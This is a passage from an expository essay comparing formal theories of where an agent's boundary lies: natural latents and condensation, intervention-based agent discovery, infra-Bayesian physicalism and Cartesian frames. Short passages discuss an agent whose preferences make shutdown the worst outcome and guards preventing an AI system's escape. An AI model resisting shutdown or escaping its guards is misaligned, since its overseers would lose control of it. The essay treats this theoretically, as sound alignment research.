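Eisenstat has since developed a more general theory, condensation, which uses many latents instead of one. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, compares it to organising a set of notebooks for an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a relevant tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, so information that several questions share goes into its own notebook. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect ways of organising the same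 observations roughly correspond. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result.

Several latents should describe an agent with parts better than one, but the moving walker is still a problem. Suppose there are four observables, the left and right ends of the row at each of the two steps. In a perfect condensation, it must be possible to work out each latent from any one of the observables it contributes to. The walker's colour fails this requirement because the walker may be at the other end. A perfect condensation exists, but its latents are the direction, the colour of whatever is on the left, and the colour of whatever is on the right. The walker's colour is split between two places, much as the walker itself was in Eisenstat's original argument.

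Demski warns that dividing observations into variables "is already putting a conceptual frame on them", and therefore prefers to think of condensation's starting variables as questions of interest. That seems sensible for a theory of concepts, but it is a serious limitation for a theory of boundaries, because an observer who asks only about fixed places will not get an answer about a moving agent.

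Problems also arise when things have no clear scale. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, gives the example of a picture of a tree. The description of the tree's overall shape stays separate from the description of its branches only if the tree is much larger than its branches, so that an observer can infer the shape without seeing any particular branch. In a random walk, two observers may reasonably cut the path into stretches at different points. Eisenstat expects that each of one observer's variables would then depend on a few of the other's without exactly matching any of them. If the same is true of agents, observers could largely agree about what is in the world and still disagree about where one agent ends.

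### From objects to agents

Stable summaries pick out objects at least as well as they pick out agents. Suppose we replace the walker with a red or blue pebble, and the wind blows the pebble and crumbs of food in the same direction, left or right. The pictures of the row have the same probabilities as before, so they have the same natural latent. The pebble even ends up near the food every time. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* makes a similar objection to blankets, using the example of a rock.

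In *What Is the Alignment Problem?*, Wentworth separately defines "basic agency" as sensing the environment and acting differently under a wide variety of conditions to bring about a particular result, which for organisms is approximate copies of themselves. The essay also argues that asking whether a language model is aligned makes sense only once someone has specified how the model is connected to its surroundings, for example through sensors and actuators or through a human user. On this view, even a perfect method for finding the model inside a computer would not determine its interface with its surroundings.

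One critic of the essay objected that the account leaves out which patterns make something look optimised for a goal, and called this "more like the whole problem". The objection seems right if observers have only a record of what happened, because the walker and the pebble can leave identical records. But an observer who moved the food would soon see the walker change course, while the pebble kept going with the wind.

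## Deriving agents from interventions and from computations

Kenton and colleagues look for agents with experiments like moving the food and watching the walker. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. A firm sets its price to maximise profit, and would set a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is as good as possible at blocking the water, but it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

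Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, two alignment researchers, instead ask whether the physical world would look different if a certain program had a different output. If it would, the universe is running that program. An agent that knows its own program can then look for itself in a description of the universe.

### Object-level variables and mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues use structural causal models, in which a formula computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. An intervention replaces one of the formulas, for example by setting a variable to a fixed value.

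Their models contain two kinds of variable. Object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion, such as which way a mouse chooses to go and where it ends up. Each object-level variable has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on its direct causes. For a mouse on an icy floor, the mechanism for its position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for its choice is its decision rule.

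Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms don't affect one another. Moving a town up a mountain changes its temperature, but not the law that relates temperature to altitude. Kenton and colleagues drop this assumption because agents violate it. A mouse's decision rule depends on how slippery the ice is, so the causal graph has an arrow from the ice's mechanism to the mouse's. These arrows can form loops, as when two players each adapt to the other's rule.

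To see the difference between the two kinds of intervention, suppose the mouse faces the same test every day and can learn only from earlier days. Moving the cheese on a single day, after the mouse has finished learning, is an object-level intervention, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. Moving it permanently is a mechanism intervention. To measure the resulting decision rule, the experimenter waits until the mouse's behaviour has settled and then counts its choices over many days.

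### Moving the cheese

The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right (D). Because of the ice, its position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The utility (U) is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the mechanisms.

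| Permanent change | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| Position matches choice with probability 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| Both changes | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |

A mouse that learns will change its rule when the experimenter moves the cheese or alters the ice. D's mechanism therefore responds to the mechanisms of both U and X. So far, the experiment shows that the mouse adapts but not what it wants, since it might care about its position as an end in itself.

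To find out why the mouse adapts, the experimenter breaks some of the links. If the mouse gets cheese at random, wherever it ends up, it stops adapting to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. U has no further effects in this model, so there is no link after it to break. If the experimenter then puts the mouse in a fixed square whatever it chooses, it also stops adapting to the cheese's location, which shows that it had adapted because of what its choices led to.

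Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from one variable's mechanism to another's "terminal" if the second mechanism still responds to the first when the first variable's later effects are removed, but stops responding when the second variable has no effects of its own. In the mouse example, only the arrow from U's mechanism to D's mechanism passes both tests, so D is a decision, U is the utility it serves, and X is an ordinary chance variable.

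### The algorithms and their guarantee

The discovery algorithm applies these tests to every variable and mechanism. To check for an arrow from W to V, it fixes all other variables by intervention, varies W, and looks for a change in the probabilities of V. The mouse's world has three object-level variables and three mechanisms, which makes 30 ordered pairs to check. The algorithm then breaks links, as above, to find which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.

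A separate algorithm uses the terminal arrows to identify agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The algorithm produces a game graph, a diagram of who decides what, with which information and for what payoff. Kenton and colleagues also give an algorithm that converts a game graph back into a graph of mechanisms.

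They prove that the discovery and identification algorithms recover the correct game graph under five assumptions:

- Every agent responds optimally to every mechanism intervention.
- An agent with several equally good rules always picks between them in the same way.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.
- Each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group, separate from those of other agents.
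- Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows.

The proof that the algorithms never wrongly classify something else as a decision relies directly on the last assumption. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure will find ideal agents where they exist, but it gives much less support to the converse claim that whatever the procedure finds is an agent. The optimality assumption is also demanding, since a real mouse may never work out how the ice behaves.

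Kenton and colleagues describe two failures when the assumption about connected groups does not hold. In one, a robot helps a person and shares that person's utility but has to learn the person's preferences by watching. The algorithm merges the robot and the person into a single agent. They count this as an error and suggest that differences in what each party remembers might separate the two. The error is awkward for alignment research because the method can't distinguish a user from an AI system that fully shares the user's goals. In the other failure, an agent's choice affects its own payoff only through another agent's reaction, and the algorithm labels the choice as chance.

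### A learner with two parts

The method resolved one confusion about incentives. In actor-critic learning, a "critic" estimates the reward for each available action, and an "actor" chooses the action with the highest estimate. The action changes the state of the world, and that state determines the reward. The critic's goal is to make its estimates accurate.

Christiano had pointed out that one could reasonably draw this system with the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its environment. Standard rules for reading incentives from such a diagram then imply that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. That is wrong, because the system is designed to get reward.

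The experiments show that the actor is also an agent, because its rule changes when the scoring of its choices changes. They also show that the critic responds to changes in how actions affect the state, while the actor doesn't if the critic's rule stays fixed. The correct graph has two agents, so an analysis of incentives designed for a single agent doesn't apply.

But if the modeller leaves out the critic's estimates and keeps only the action, the state and the reward, the procedure finds a single agent that tries to influence both the state and the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both graphs as accurate, with the second less detailed. That seems right for a study of incentives, but if both graphs are accurate, we can't ask how many agents the system contains until someone has chosen the variables.

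### Choosing the variables and the time of the test

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this dependence with three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out only correctness makes the thermometer the utility. Kenton and colleagues accept that a choice of variables is a frame and that what counts as a decision depends on it, a position close to that of Abel and colleagues.

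The result of the test also depends on when the intervention happens. A change to the heater or the training environment can alter the resulting rule only if it comes before the design or training is finished. This is why a finished thermostat and a frozen learned policy generally fail the test, while the thermostat together with its designers passes, as does the training process. By choosing when to intervene and who can find out about it, an experimenter also chooses which of these systems to test.

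It must also be clear how to measure and set each chosen variable, and no value of one variable may rule out a value of another. "The smell at the walker's cell" fails the first condition, because it can be set by moving the food or by moving the walker, and these have different consequences. The experiments can therefore show that a walker is an agent once there is a suitable variable for its choices, but they don't supply that variable.

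### Work since 2024

Later researchers seem to have developed the idea more than they have applied the algorithm. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which was inspired by Kenton and colleagues, describes their algorithm as theoretical. It also objects that the algorithm assumes some variables represent utilities and gives a yes-or-no answer where a degree would be more natural. The paper's own measure is continuous and uses predictive accuracy in ordinary causal models.

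Its most serious objection is that the line between mechanisms and object-level variables is arbitrary. One can describe essentially the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. The line also matters for a language model with frozen weights, which may change its plan when a user tells it that a tool now works differently. The model fails the test if the user's message counts as an observation, because it is then following one fixed rule, but it passes if the message is just the way it is informed of a changed mechanism.

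*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) uses interventions in the other direction, starting with a known agent and working out the causal structure of its world. Its method mixes two interventions in varying proportions and finds the point where the agent's best decision switches. Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese to the left on a randomly chosen fraction of days. A mouse that adapts optimally will switch from right to left when this fraction passes 4/9, because 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. Someone who sees only the switch can work backwards to the original 0.9. This supports the view that adaptive behaviour carries information about causes, but the method requires the decision variable and the utility to be known in advance.

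### Hypotheses about physics and programs

Kosoy and Appel's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, addresses a problem with agents like AIXI. The laws of physics describe things like particles and fields, but AIXI has to predict its own percepts. Each of its hypotheses therefore needs bridge rules, extra code that translates the state of the world into what the agent's sensors will register, and these rules can be very complicated.

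In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan (2022) asked why this matters, and Kosoy gave the example of a towel thrown over an AI system's camera. For an agent that thinks in pixels, "the laws of physics change when every pixel goes black" is a simple hypothesis, because an all-black image is easy to describe. In terms of particles, the event is extremely complicated, and no physicist would expect it to affect the fundamental laws. An agent that thinks in pixels also has trouble making sense of evolution, or of anything else that happened before it existed.

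A hypothesis in Kosoy and Appel's theory describes the world without giving the agent a special place. It is a joint belief about the physical universe and a "computational universe". The physical part describes the universe's state or history in whatever terms the hypothesis uses, from atoms to tennis balls. The computational universe is a list of outputs, one for each program. Only one list can be correct, but nobody knows the outputs of all programs, so the agent has to consider many lists.

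The two parts can depend on each other. If someone runs a program and its output appears on a screen, different outputs correspond to different physical states. The theory uses this dependence to determine which programs the universe is running.

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes a joint belief about physics and computation and adds the set of computational universes, or lists of program outputs, that the physical facts leave open. Each possibility becomes a triple (γ, α, φ), where γ is the correct list, α is the set of lists still open, and φ is the physical state. If all the lists in α give the same output for a program, the physical facts settle that output and the program is running. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (April 2025) uses the example of 7 × 9. This computation would be running nowhere only if nobody had ever entered it into a working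 calculator, done it mentally, or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

A belief about triples has to pass two tests:

1. The correct list γ is always a member of α.
2. If we replace γ with other members of α, according to any rule, the result is still a belief about γ and φ that the original hypothesis permits.

The second test excludes cases where the replacement falls outside α. The idea is that if physics does not determine an output, changing that output should make no physical difference.

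Let the program be the heated room's controller. Its input is "cold", and it can output "on" or "off". The table shows what happens if we suppose the program isn't running, so both outputs are in α, and then replace one output with the other.

| What the hypothesis gives for the output | Effect on the room | Result of the replacement | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probabilities | warm after "on", cold after "off" | "off" with a warm room, which is forbidden | the program is running |
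| No probabilities | none | another permitted case | the program may not be running |
| "On" for certain | none | "off", which is forbidden | the program counts as running |
| 50% "on", 50% "off" | none | "off" for certain, which is forbidden | the program counts as running |

The answers in the first two rows are sensible. They depend on the hypothesis leaving the output completely uncertain, without assigning it a probability. The theory can do this because infra-Bayesianism represents beliefs as sets of probability distributions and judges each choice by the worst distribution in the set.

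The last two rows show why an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis won't do. It consists of a single probability distribution, so changing the output also changes the probabilities, and the hypothesis forbids the change even if the output has no effect on anything physical. Every program then counts as running, including programs that no machine has ever run. (The theory also admits partial beliefs, whose probabilities add up to less than one. In the 50–50 case, the conclusion holds strictly only for complete beliefs.)

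A program can also be running with a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose there are again no probabilities for the output, but the room becomes warm with probability 0.9 after "on" and 0.1 after "off". The two distributions overlap by 0.2. We would see the same distributions if the controller's output had no effect on the room 20% of the time and determined whether it became warm the other 80%, so the program is running with probability at least 0.8.

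### How an agent finds itself

An agent's source code is a program that takes a history as input and outputs an action. If the universe runs this program on a certain history, the universe contains the agent with that history of observations. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent imagines its program raising the left hand when given "red room" as input, and then imagines it raising the right hand on the same input. If the physical universe differs between the two cases, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

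This replaces hand-written bridge rules with a general test, which also handles the case of an identical thermostat next door. Two thermostats from the same production line run the same program, so if we suppose that the program outputs "on" for a given input, both heaters change. The agent's policy and its environment are therefore no longer independent. Damage is also easy to represent, because when a controller melts, the universe stops running its program.

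The bridge transform, however, identifies which programs are running on which inputs, without drawing a line around any matter or determining how many copies of a program there are. Kosoy thinks the number of copies is not a well-defined quantity. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies of a program, but it is much less clear how many copies there are on one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. For the same reason, the theory doesn't determine whether the sensor or the switch belongs to the agent.

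To choose a policy, the agent supposes that its program follows each one in turn and works out the worst expected loss. Someone could run the program on a fake history, so the agent takes responsibility for its output only if the universe also ran the program at every earlier point in that history and the recorded actions are the ones it would have taken. Kosoy explained that without this rule, the agent couldn't trust its memory and so couldn't learn. When Filan asked what the theory guarantees, Kosoy said that they had not yet proved any bounds on the agent's losses.

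The agent's losses also depend only on which programs are running and on their outputs. An agent that wants paperclips, for instance, must want the universe to run computations of a physical world that contains paperclips. It values a simulation of that world as much as the world itself. Kosoy said that people could find this objectionable or liberating. People who want a physically warm room will probably find it a serious drawback that the agent would value a simulated one just as much.

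### The monotonicity problem

The original bridge transform can show that a program is running, but never that it isn't. This is because the replacement test checks a belief against fewer replacements when α contains fewer lists. If α contains only the correct list, there is nothing to replace it with, so the belief that every program is running always passes.

Kosoy's justification is that any description of the universe might be incomplete. A description in terms of quantum fields might leave out smaller structures that run further programs. An agent that keeps looking for finer descriptions can never be sure it has found the last one.

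This has strange effects when combined with worst-case reasoning. Suppose an agent assigns a loss of 1 to the running of a program in which someone suffers, and could prevent it by switching off a computer, which adds a loss of 0.1. In the worst case, the program is running somewhere whether or not the agent switches the computer off. The agent's worst-case loss is therefore 1.1 if it acts and 1 if it does nothing, so it does nothing.

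The agent's preferences therefore have to be monotonic, meaning that running more programs can never be worse than running fewer. Kosoy called this "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework". An agent that cares only about its own experiences must rank ceasing to run as the worst possible outcome. Many people think that some lives are worse than no life, so the theory can't describe their values. The theory would also be a bad basis for an AI system that people need to be able to switch off.

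*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposes a "conservative" bridge transform. Ogren credits Kosoy with all the mathematics behind it. The transform starts with the beliefs that pass the original tests and keeps those with the largest possible sets α, along with whatever else is needed to make the result a valid hypothesis. Roughly, a program now counts as running only if the physical facts require it. If switching off the computer removes every physical trace of the suffering program's output, the agent can conclude that the program isn't running. The agent's loss is then 0.1 instead of 1, so it switches the computer off.

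The drawback is that learning more can add possibilities that the agent had ruled out. Ogren's counterexample has a single physical state and two possible computational universes, 1 and 2. An agent that doesn't know which universe is correct concludes that physics is compatible with both, so no computation that would distinguish them is running. If the agent then learns that universe 1 is correct, it concludes that physics determines which universe is correct and that the computation is running. The original transform includes this possibility from the start.

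One could defend the second conclusion by arguing that nobody can know the answer to a computation unless something has computed it. The first conclusion is the problem, because it turns complete ignorance into confidence that physics and computation are unconnected. Kosoy's worry about finer descriptions is about this same kind of confidence. The new transform is still an improvement for representing human values, but it is too early to tell whether agents that use it can learn reliably. Ogren describes the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap.

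### Source code as a starting point

Kenton and colleagues' method requires a list of variables and a way to intervene on them, but no knowledge of how the agent works inside. Kosoy and Appel's method lets each hypothesis describe the physical world in its own way, but it requires the agent's source code. A program can obtain its own code by a standard technique called quining, so it is reasonable to give that code to an agent that is looking for itself. An outsider who wants to know whether a large network contains an agent would first need a candidate program.

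It may also be unclear which program is the agent. For a language model, it could be the network alone, the network with the procedure that samples its words, or a larger program that also calls tools. These programs have different inputs and outputs, so picking one also means picking an interface. Very simple agents raise another difficulty. The controller in the heated room only copies a symbol, as do countless other devices, so almost any universe with electronics runs the controller's program.

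The two "what if" questions also differ in whether an experiment can answer them. An experimenter can move the cheese and wait for the mouse to adapt, but nobody can make a fixed program give a different output for the same input, because it would then be a different program. Kosoy and Appel's agent therefore has to answer its question by reasoning from its own hypotheses, and its answer can only be as good as the links between programs and physics that those hypotheses contain.

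## The boundary as a choice of frame: Cartesian frames

Kosoy and Appel's agent can look for itself only after someone has specified which program it is, and Kenton and colleagues can run their experiments only after someone has picked the variables. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this kind of choice explicit in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), where a boundary is one of many ways to carve up a set of possible worlds. The theory provides tools for working out what an agent can do and learn under each boundary, and for moving between boundaries.

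### The heated room as a matrix

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that maps each pair (a, e) to a world in W, written a·e. If A and E are finite, the frame is a table with a row for each agent option, a column for each environment option, and a world in each cell.

Suppose the day is either cold or mild, and a thermostat determines whether the heater runs. Each world specifies only whether the day is cold or mild and whether the heater runs. At first the thermostat has three options.

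| Agent's option | Cold day | Mild day |
|---|---|---|
| "On" | cold, heater on | mild, heater on |
| "Off" | cold, heater off | mild, heater off |
| "On if cold" | cold, heater on | mild, heater off |

Each row is a complete policy, so "on if cold" is a single option. AIXI's formalism starts with lists of actions and percepts. A frame has neither, but Garrabrant recovers something like them from the pattern of worlds in the table.

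A property of the world is a set of worlds. "The heater is on", for instance, is the set containing "cold, heater on" and "mild, heater on". An agent can ensure a property S if at least one row lies entirely inside S, and can prevent it if at least one row lies entirely outside:

S is ensurable if there is an a in A such that a·e is in S for every e in E

S is preventable if there is an a in A such that a·e is outside S for every e in E

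A property is controllable if the agent can both ensure it and prevent it. The thermostat controls whether the heater is on, because the row "on" ensures it and the row "off" prevents it. It doesn't control whether the day is cold, because every row contains one cold world and one mild world.

Observing a property means being able to make one's choice depend on it in any way at all. For any two options a₀ and a₁, there has to be a further option that gives the same world as a₀ whenever the result is in S, and the same world as a₁ whenever it isn't. Take "the day is cold" as S. If a₀ is "on" and a₁ is "off", the option we need is "on if cold", which is in the table. If a₀ is "off" and a₁ is "on", we need "off if cold", which isn't. The thermostat therefore cannot yet observe that the day is cold. We can add the missing row:

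| Agent's option | Cold day | Mild day |
|---|---|---|
| "Off if cold" | cold, heater off | mild, heater on |

The four rows now cover every combination of what the heater does on a cold day and what it does on a mild one. Any mixture of two rows is itself a row, so "the day is cold" is observable. The new row also lets the thermostat control another property, "the heater is on exactly when the day is cold", which "on if cold" ensures and "off if cold" prevents.

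Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory in the *Alignment Newsletter*, calls this test "very black-or-white", since one missing policy is enough to fail it. It can also give surprising results for agents with few options. A thermostat that has only "off" and "on if cold" does observe the day, because following one option on cold days and the other on other days always amounts to one of those two. If it also has "on", it no longer observes the day, because "off if cold" is missing. With that option added, it observes the day again. An agent with only one option, such as a finished thermostat that follows a fixed rule, observes everything and controls nothing, because it has no second option to mix with the first. Observing in this theory means only that no conditional policy is missing, so it doesn't require receiving a signal.

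### Why an agent can't observe what it controls

The four-row thermostat cannot observe whether the heater is on, however many rows we add. If it could, it would have an option that matches "off" in worlds where the heater is on and matches "on" in worlds where the heater is off. Suppose it takes this option on a cold day. If the heater is on, the option has to match "off", so the heater is off. If the heater is off, the option has to match "on", so the heater is on. Both cases are contradictory, so no such option can exist.

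The general proof works column by column. If a column contains one world inside S and another outside it, their rows can be combined to produce the same contradiction. For an observable property, each column must therefore lie entirely inside S or entirely outside it, so the environment alone determines whether the property holds. But a controllable property has one row entirely inside S and another entirely outside, so every column contains worlds of both kinds. No property can therefore be both observable and controllable as long as the environment has at least one option. A property that the agent can both observe and ensure is true in every world in the table.

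A property can be the same down each column and still not be observable. "The day is cold" was the same down each column of the three-row table, but it was not observable because the table lacked a row that the test requires.

The result partly replaces the labelled interface used in other theories. The weather and the heater fall on different sides even though the frame doesn't label one as an input and the other as an output. Garrabrant also takes the result as a hint about time, because whatever an agent can observe must in some sense come before whatever it controls.

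### A smaller agent in the same worlds

The table so far treats the whole thermostat as the agent. Suppose the installer may have wired the sensor backwards, so that it reads "mild" on cold days and "cold" on mild ones. If the wiring belongs to the agent, each option combines one of two wirings with one of four controller rules. That makes eight rows, but some are duplicates, because heating when a backwards sensor reads "mild" is the same as heating when a correct one reads "cold". Garrabrant and colleagues count frames as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows and columns, and removing the duplicates here leaves the four rows we already had.

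If the controller alone is the agent, the wiring moves into the environment. The possible worlds are the same as before.

| Controller's option | Cold, sensor correct | Cold, sensor backwards | Mild, sensor correct | Mild, sensor backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "On" | cold, on | cold, on | mild, on | mild, on |
| "Off" | cold, off | cold, off | mild, off | mild, off |
| "On if it reads cold" | cold, on | cold, off | mild, off | mild, on |
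| "Off if it reads cold" | cold, off | cold, on | mild, on | mild, off |

After one component moves across the boundary, the controller still controls whether the heater is on. But it can no longer observe whether the day is cold, because no row has the heater on in both cold columns and off in both mild ones. For the same reason, it can no longer ensure that the heater is on exactly when the day is cold.

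These tables contain no probabilities, so the second one is the same whether installers wire one sensor in a thousand backwards or half of them. Without probabilities, the theory can't distinguish a sensor that is right 90% of the time from one that guesses. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding them as future work.

### Subagents and moving between frames

Garrabrant uses "externalising" to mean moving part of an agent into its environment. The agent that remains is a subagent of the original. The controller is a subagent of the thermostat, just as a player is a subagent of a football team. The rest of the team joins the opponents and the referee in the player's environment.

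An agent can also become a subagent of its former self by making a commitment, which deletes rows. A thermostat that commits to never heating on mild days keeps only "off" and "on if cold". *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* (2020) treats being part of a larger agent and having made a commitment as two cases of one concept. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent relation can be broken into two steps, in which the larger agent commits to some of its options and then part of what is left moves into the environment.

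To compare two frames more generally, we need a pair of translations. One turns each option of the weaker agent into an option of the stronger agent. The other turns each environment the stronger agent might face into one for the weaker. The two must always agree on the resulting world. The controller's rules translate into the thermostat's options if "cold day" becomes "cold, sensor correct" and "mild day" becomes "mild, sensor correct", so the thermostat can ensure anything the controller can. No such pair exists in the other direction, because the thermostat can ensure heating on exactly the cold days and the controller can't.

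A subagent need not be physically smaller than the agent it belongs to. Suppose Alice can choose cake, choose pie, or let Bob decide. Alice is a subagent of the team of Alice and Bob, which chooses cake or pie. But if Alice commits to not asking Bob, she too is left with a choice between cake and pie, so her new frame is equivalent to the team's. The team is therefore also a subagent of Alice. The subagent relation depends on what each agent can bring about, so a diagram of nested boxes would misrepresent it.

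The same operation gives the theory an account of time. At the start of a chess game, Alice cannot observe Bob's first move, because her own first move can't depend on it. If we treat her first move as part of the environment, the remaining frame describes the rest of her decisions, which can depend on what Bob did. Repeating this for each move produces a series of agents that control less and observe more. Unlike AIXI's formula, a frame doesn't need an agent that keeps the same decision procedure throughout its life, and its worlds can include some in which the agent never exists. One of Garrabrant's examples has a column in which every row gives the same world, because a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Adding this column means that the agent controls nothing, though it can still ensure that, if there is no meteor, it carries an umbrella.

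### Dividing objects and factoring states

Garrabrant returned to the subject in *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), partly in response to Critch's work on the boundaries of living systems. The essay compares two ways of identifying an agent, by listing the objects it consists of or by saying which features of the world's state are its own.

Take a world of three objects, a memory, a switch and a room, each with two possible states. We can put the memory and the switch inside the agent and leave the room outside. This is a partition of the objects. The whole world has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, and the partition splits them into 4 possible states of the agent and 2 of the environment. Every pair of an agent state and an environment state is exactly one state of the world. Garrabrant writes this as S = A × E and calls it factoring the state space. (The general definition of a Cartesian frame is looser,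 and lets different pairs lead to the same world, as they do in the heated room.)

Every partition of the objects gives a factorisation, but some factorisations don't come from any partition. Suppose the world consists of a switch that is on or off and a room that is warm or cold, which gives four states. We could describe each state by asking whether the room is warm and whether the switch suits the room, meaning that it is on in a cold room or off in a warm one. Each pair of answers picks out exactly one state, so these two questions factor the state space just as "switch" and "room" do. But whether the switch suits the room depends on both objects, so it is not the state of either one. There are three ways to factor these four states into a pair of yes-or-no questions, and only one of them asks about each object separately.

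This matters because the world doesn't come already divided into the right objects. Physical objects work well enough for describing countries, since some atoms belong to Canada, some to the United States, and a few are ambiguous. They work much less well for a gene, a meme or an algorithm, which can exist in many places at once and survive the loss of any one copy. Garrabrant expects such "informational organisms" to become more powerful relative to physical ones, and wants a theory that can describe them. He also argues that starting from given objects means starting with half the problem solved, but concedes that this argument is weaker than it sounds, because dividing the world into objects is a different kind of step from drawing a boundary around some of them.

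A partition can enclose either or both of two thermostats from the same production line, but it can't enclose the program they share. In functional decision theory, an agent chooses the output of a function and counts everything that computes this function as itself. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch thinks this only moves the boundary problem to the space of possible algorithms, where someone still has to decide when two nearly identical programs count as one.

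### Thick boundaries

In a simple partition, everything is either inside or outside. Garrabrant calls such a boundary thin. Critch's boundaries, like cell membranes, are thick. Garrabrant represents a thick boundary as the overlap between the inside and the outside.

If the switch is the boundary in the world of three objects, the agent is now the memory and the switch, and the environment is the switch and the room. Each has 4 states, which would give 16 combinations, but the world has only 8 states because both include the switch, which can only be in one position at a time. For each of the switch's 2 positions, the memory and the room can each be in 2 states, in any combination, which gives 4 + 4 = 8. Once the boundary's state is fixed, the inside and the outside can vary separately. A Markov blanket has the same pattern, but it concerns how probable the combinations are rather than which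 ones are possible.

When posting the essay a month after writing it, Garrabrant pointed out that its mathematics cannot express the direction in which influence crosses the boundary. Critch's definition expresses this direction by separating the active part of the boundary from the passive part.

Critch's reply to *Boundaries vs Frames* was mostly about terminology. Garrabrant had used "boundary" for dividing objects and "frame" for factoring states. Critch wanted to keep "boundary" for both, because social boundaries are real enough to matter but hard to describe as divisions between particles, and proposed distinguishing the two as "part" and "factor". A boundary part is the b in a partition of objects, v ⊔ b ⊔ e, where ⊔ joins sets that don't overlap, and a boundary factor is the B in a factorisation of states, V × B × E. Garrabrant agreed completely. Critch had already described the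 formalism in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* as very similar to a Cartesian frame extended over time, with the agent split into boundary and viscera.

### Giving up on one true factorisation

*Boundaries vs Frames* notes in parentheses that finite factored sets, Garrabrant's next theory after Cartesian frames, was largely an attempt to discover the one true factorisation underlying all the others. Garrabrant now thinks that "things won't be that simple", and that we may need to reason with several frames at once when no finer frame underlies them all.

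The switch and the room show how this could happen. "Switch" and "room" factor the four states, and so do "room" and "suits the room". Neither pair can be split further, since a yes-or-no question has no smaller factors. So no deeper factorisation of these four states produces both descriptions.

This is evidence for treating the boundary as a choice, but far from proof. Garrabrant reports a change of expectation without showing that the search must fail, and a more detailed set of worlds might favour one description over the other. Still, Garrabrant spent years trying to derive the structure, and the change was not sudden, since a footnote to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* had already suggested that the world may have no single "true" set of variables.

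### The case for choosing

The best argument for letting the modeller choose is that several boundaries are often correct at once, and the interesting facts are about how they relate. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a personal assistant might be a subagent of a corporation's sales department and of the whole corporation, but not of its finance department. A procedure that returned only one boundary would lose these relationships. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues accepted two different graphs of the same actor-critic learner as accurate, but a theory of frames is meant to specify exactly how two such descriptions are related.

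Choosing the boundary openly also shows which conclusions depend on it. In the heated room, "the agent controls the heater" is true of both the thermostat and the controller, but "the agent observes the day" is true only of the thermostat. This helps in safety analysis, where people may disagree about whether an AI system includes its tools, its memory files or its user.

Results can also carry over from one boundary to another. A larger agent can ensure whatever its subagents can, so a proof that a whole AI system can't ensure some outcome also applies to every part of it. But a system that can't ensure its own escape might still escape if its guards were careless. The guards want to know whether they can prevent an escape whatever the system does. We can pose that question in the theory by swapping the rows and columns, which turns the environment into the agent, and asking what the guards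 can ensure.

Cartesian frames also make some old disputes about the interface less pressing, such as whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words. An agent that can ensure certain movements can also ensure whatever follows from them, so both count as output. The same reasoning applies to Sutton and Barto's driver, whose actions might be muscle twitches or turns of the wheel.

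### What the frame leaves open

The formalism doesn't help anyone decide which frame to use. Shah warns readers not to expect a result that shows how to find the agents in a neural network. Shah's first example is the Earth's atmosphere, which "chooses" whether to trap sunlight while the ice sheets "choose" whether to melt. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if only one does, and cool if neither does. The atmosphere can prevent a hot world by not trapping sunlight, and can ensure a neutral or hot one by trapping it. Shah picked this example because the atmosphere is plainly not an agent, and the definitions still apply to it easily. In the heated-room example, swapping the rows and columns makes the weather an agent that controls whether the day is cold.

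A defender can reply that the theory is a calculus, and that arithmetic doesn't determine what we should count. I think that fairly describes the theory's purpose.

But it means the standard for a good boundary has to come from elsewhere, such as Critch's measure of leakage or Kenton and colleagues' test of adaptation.

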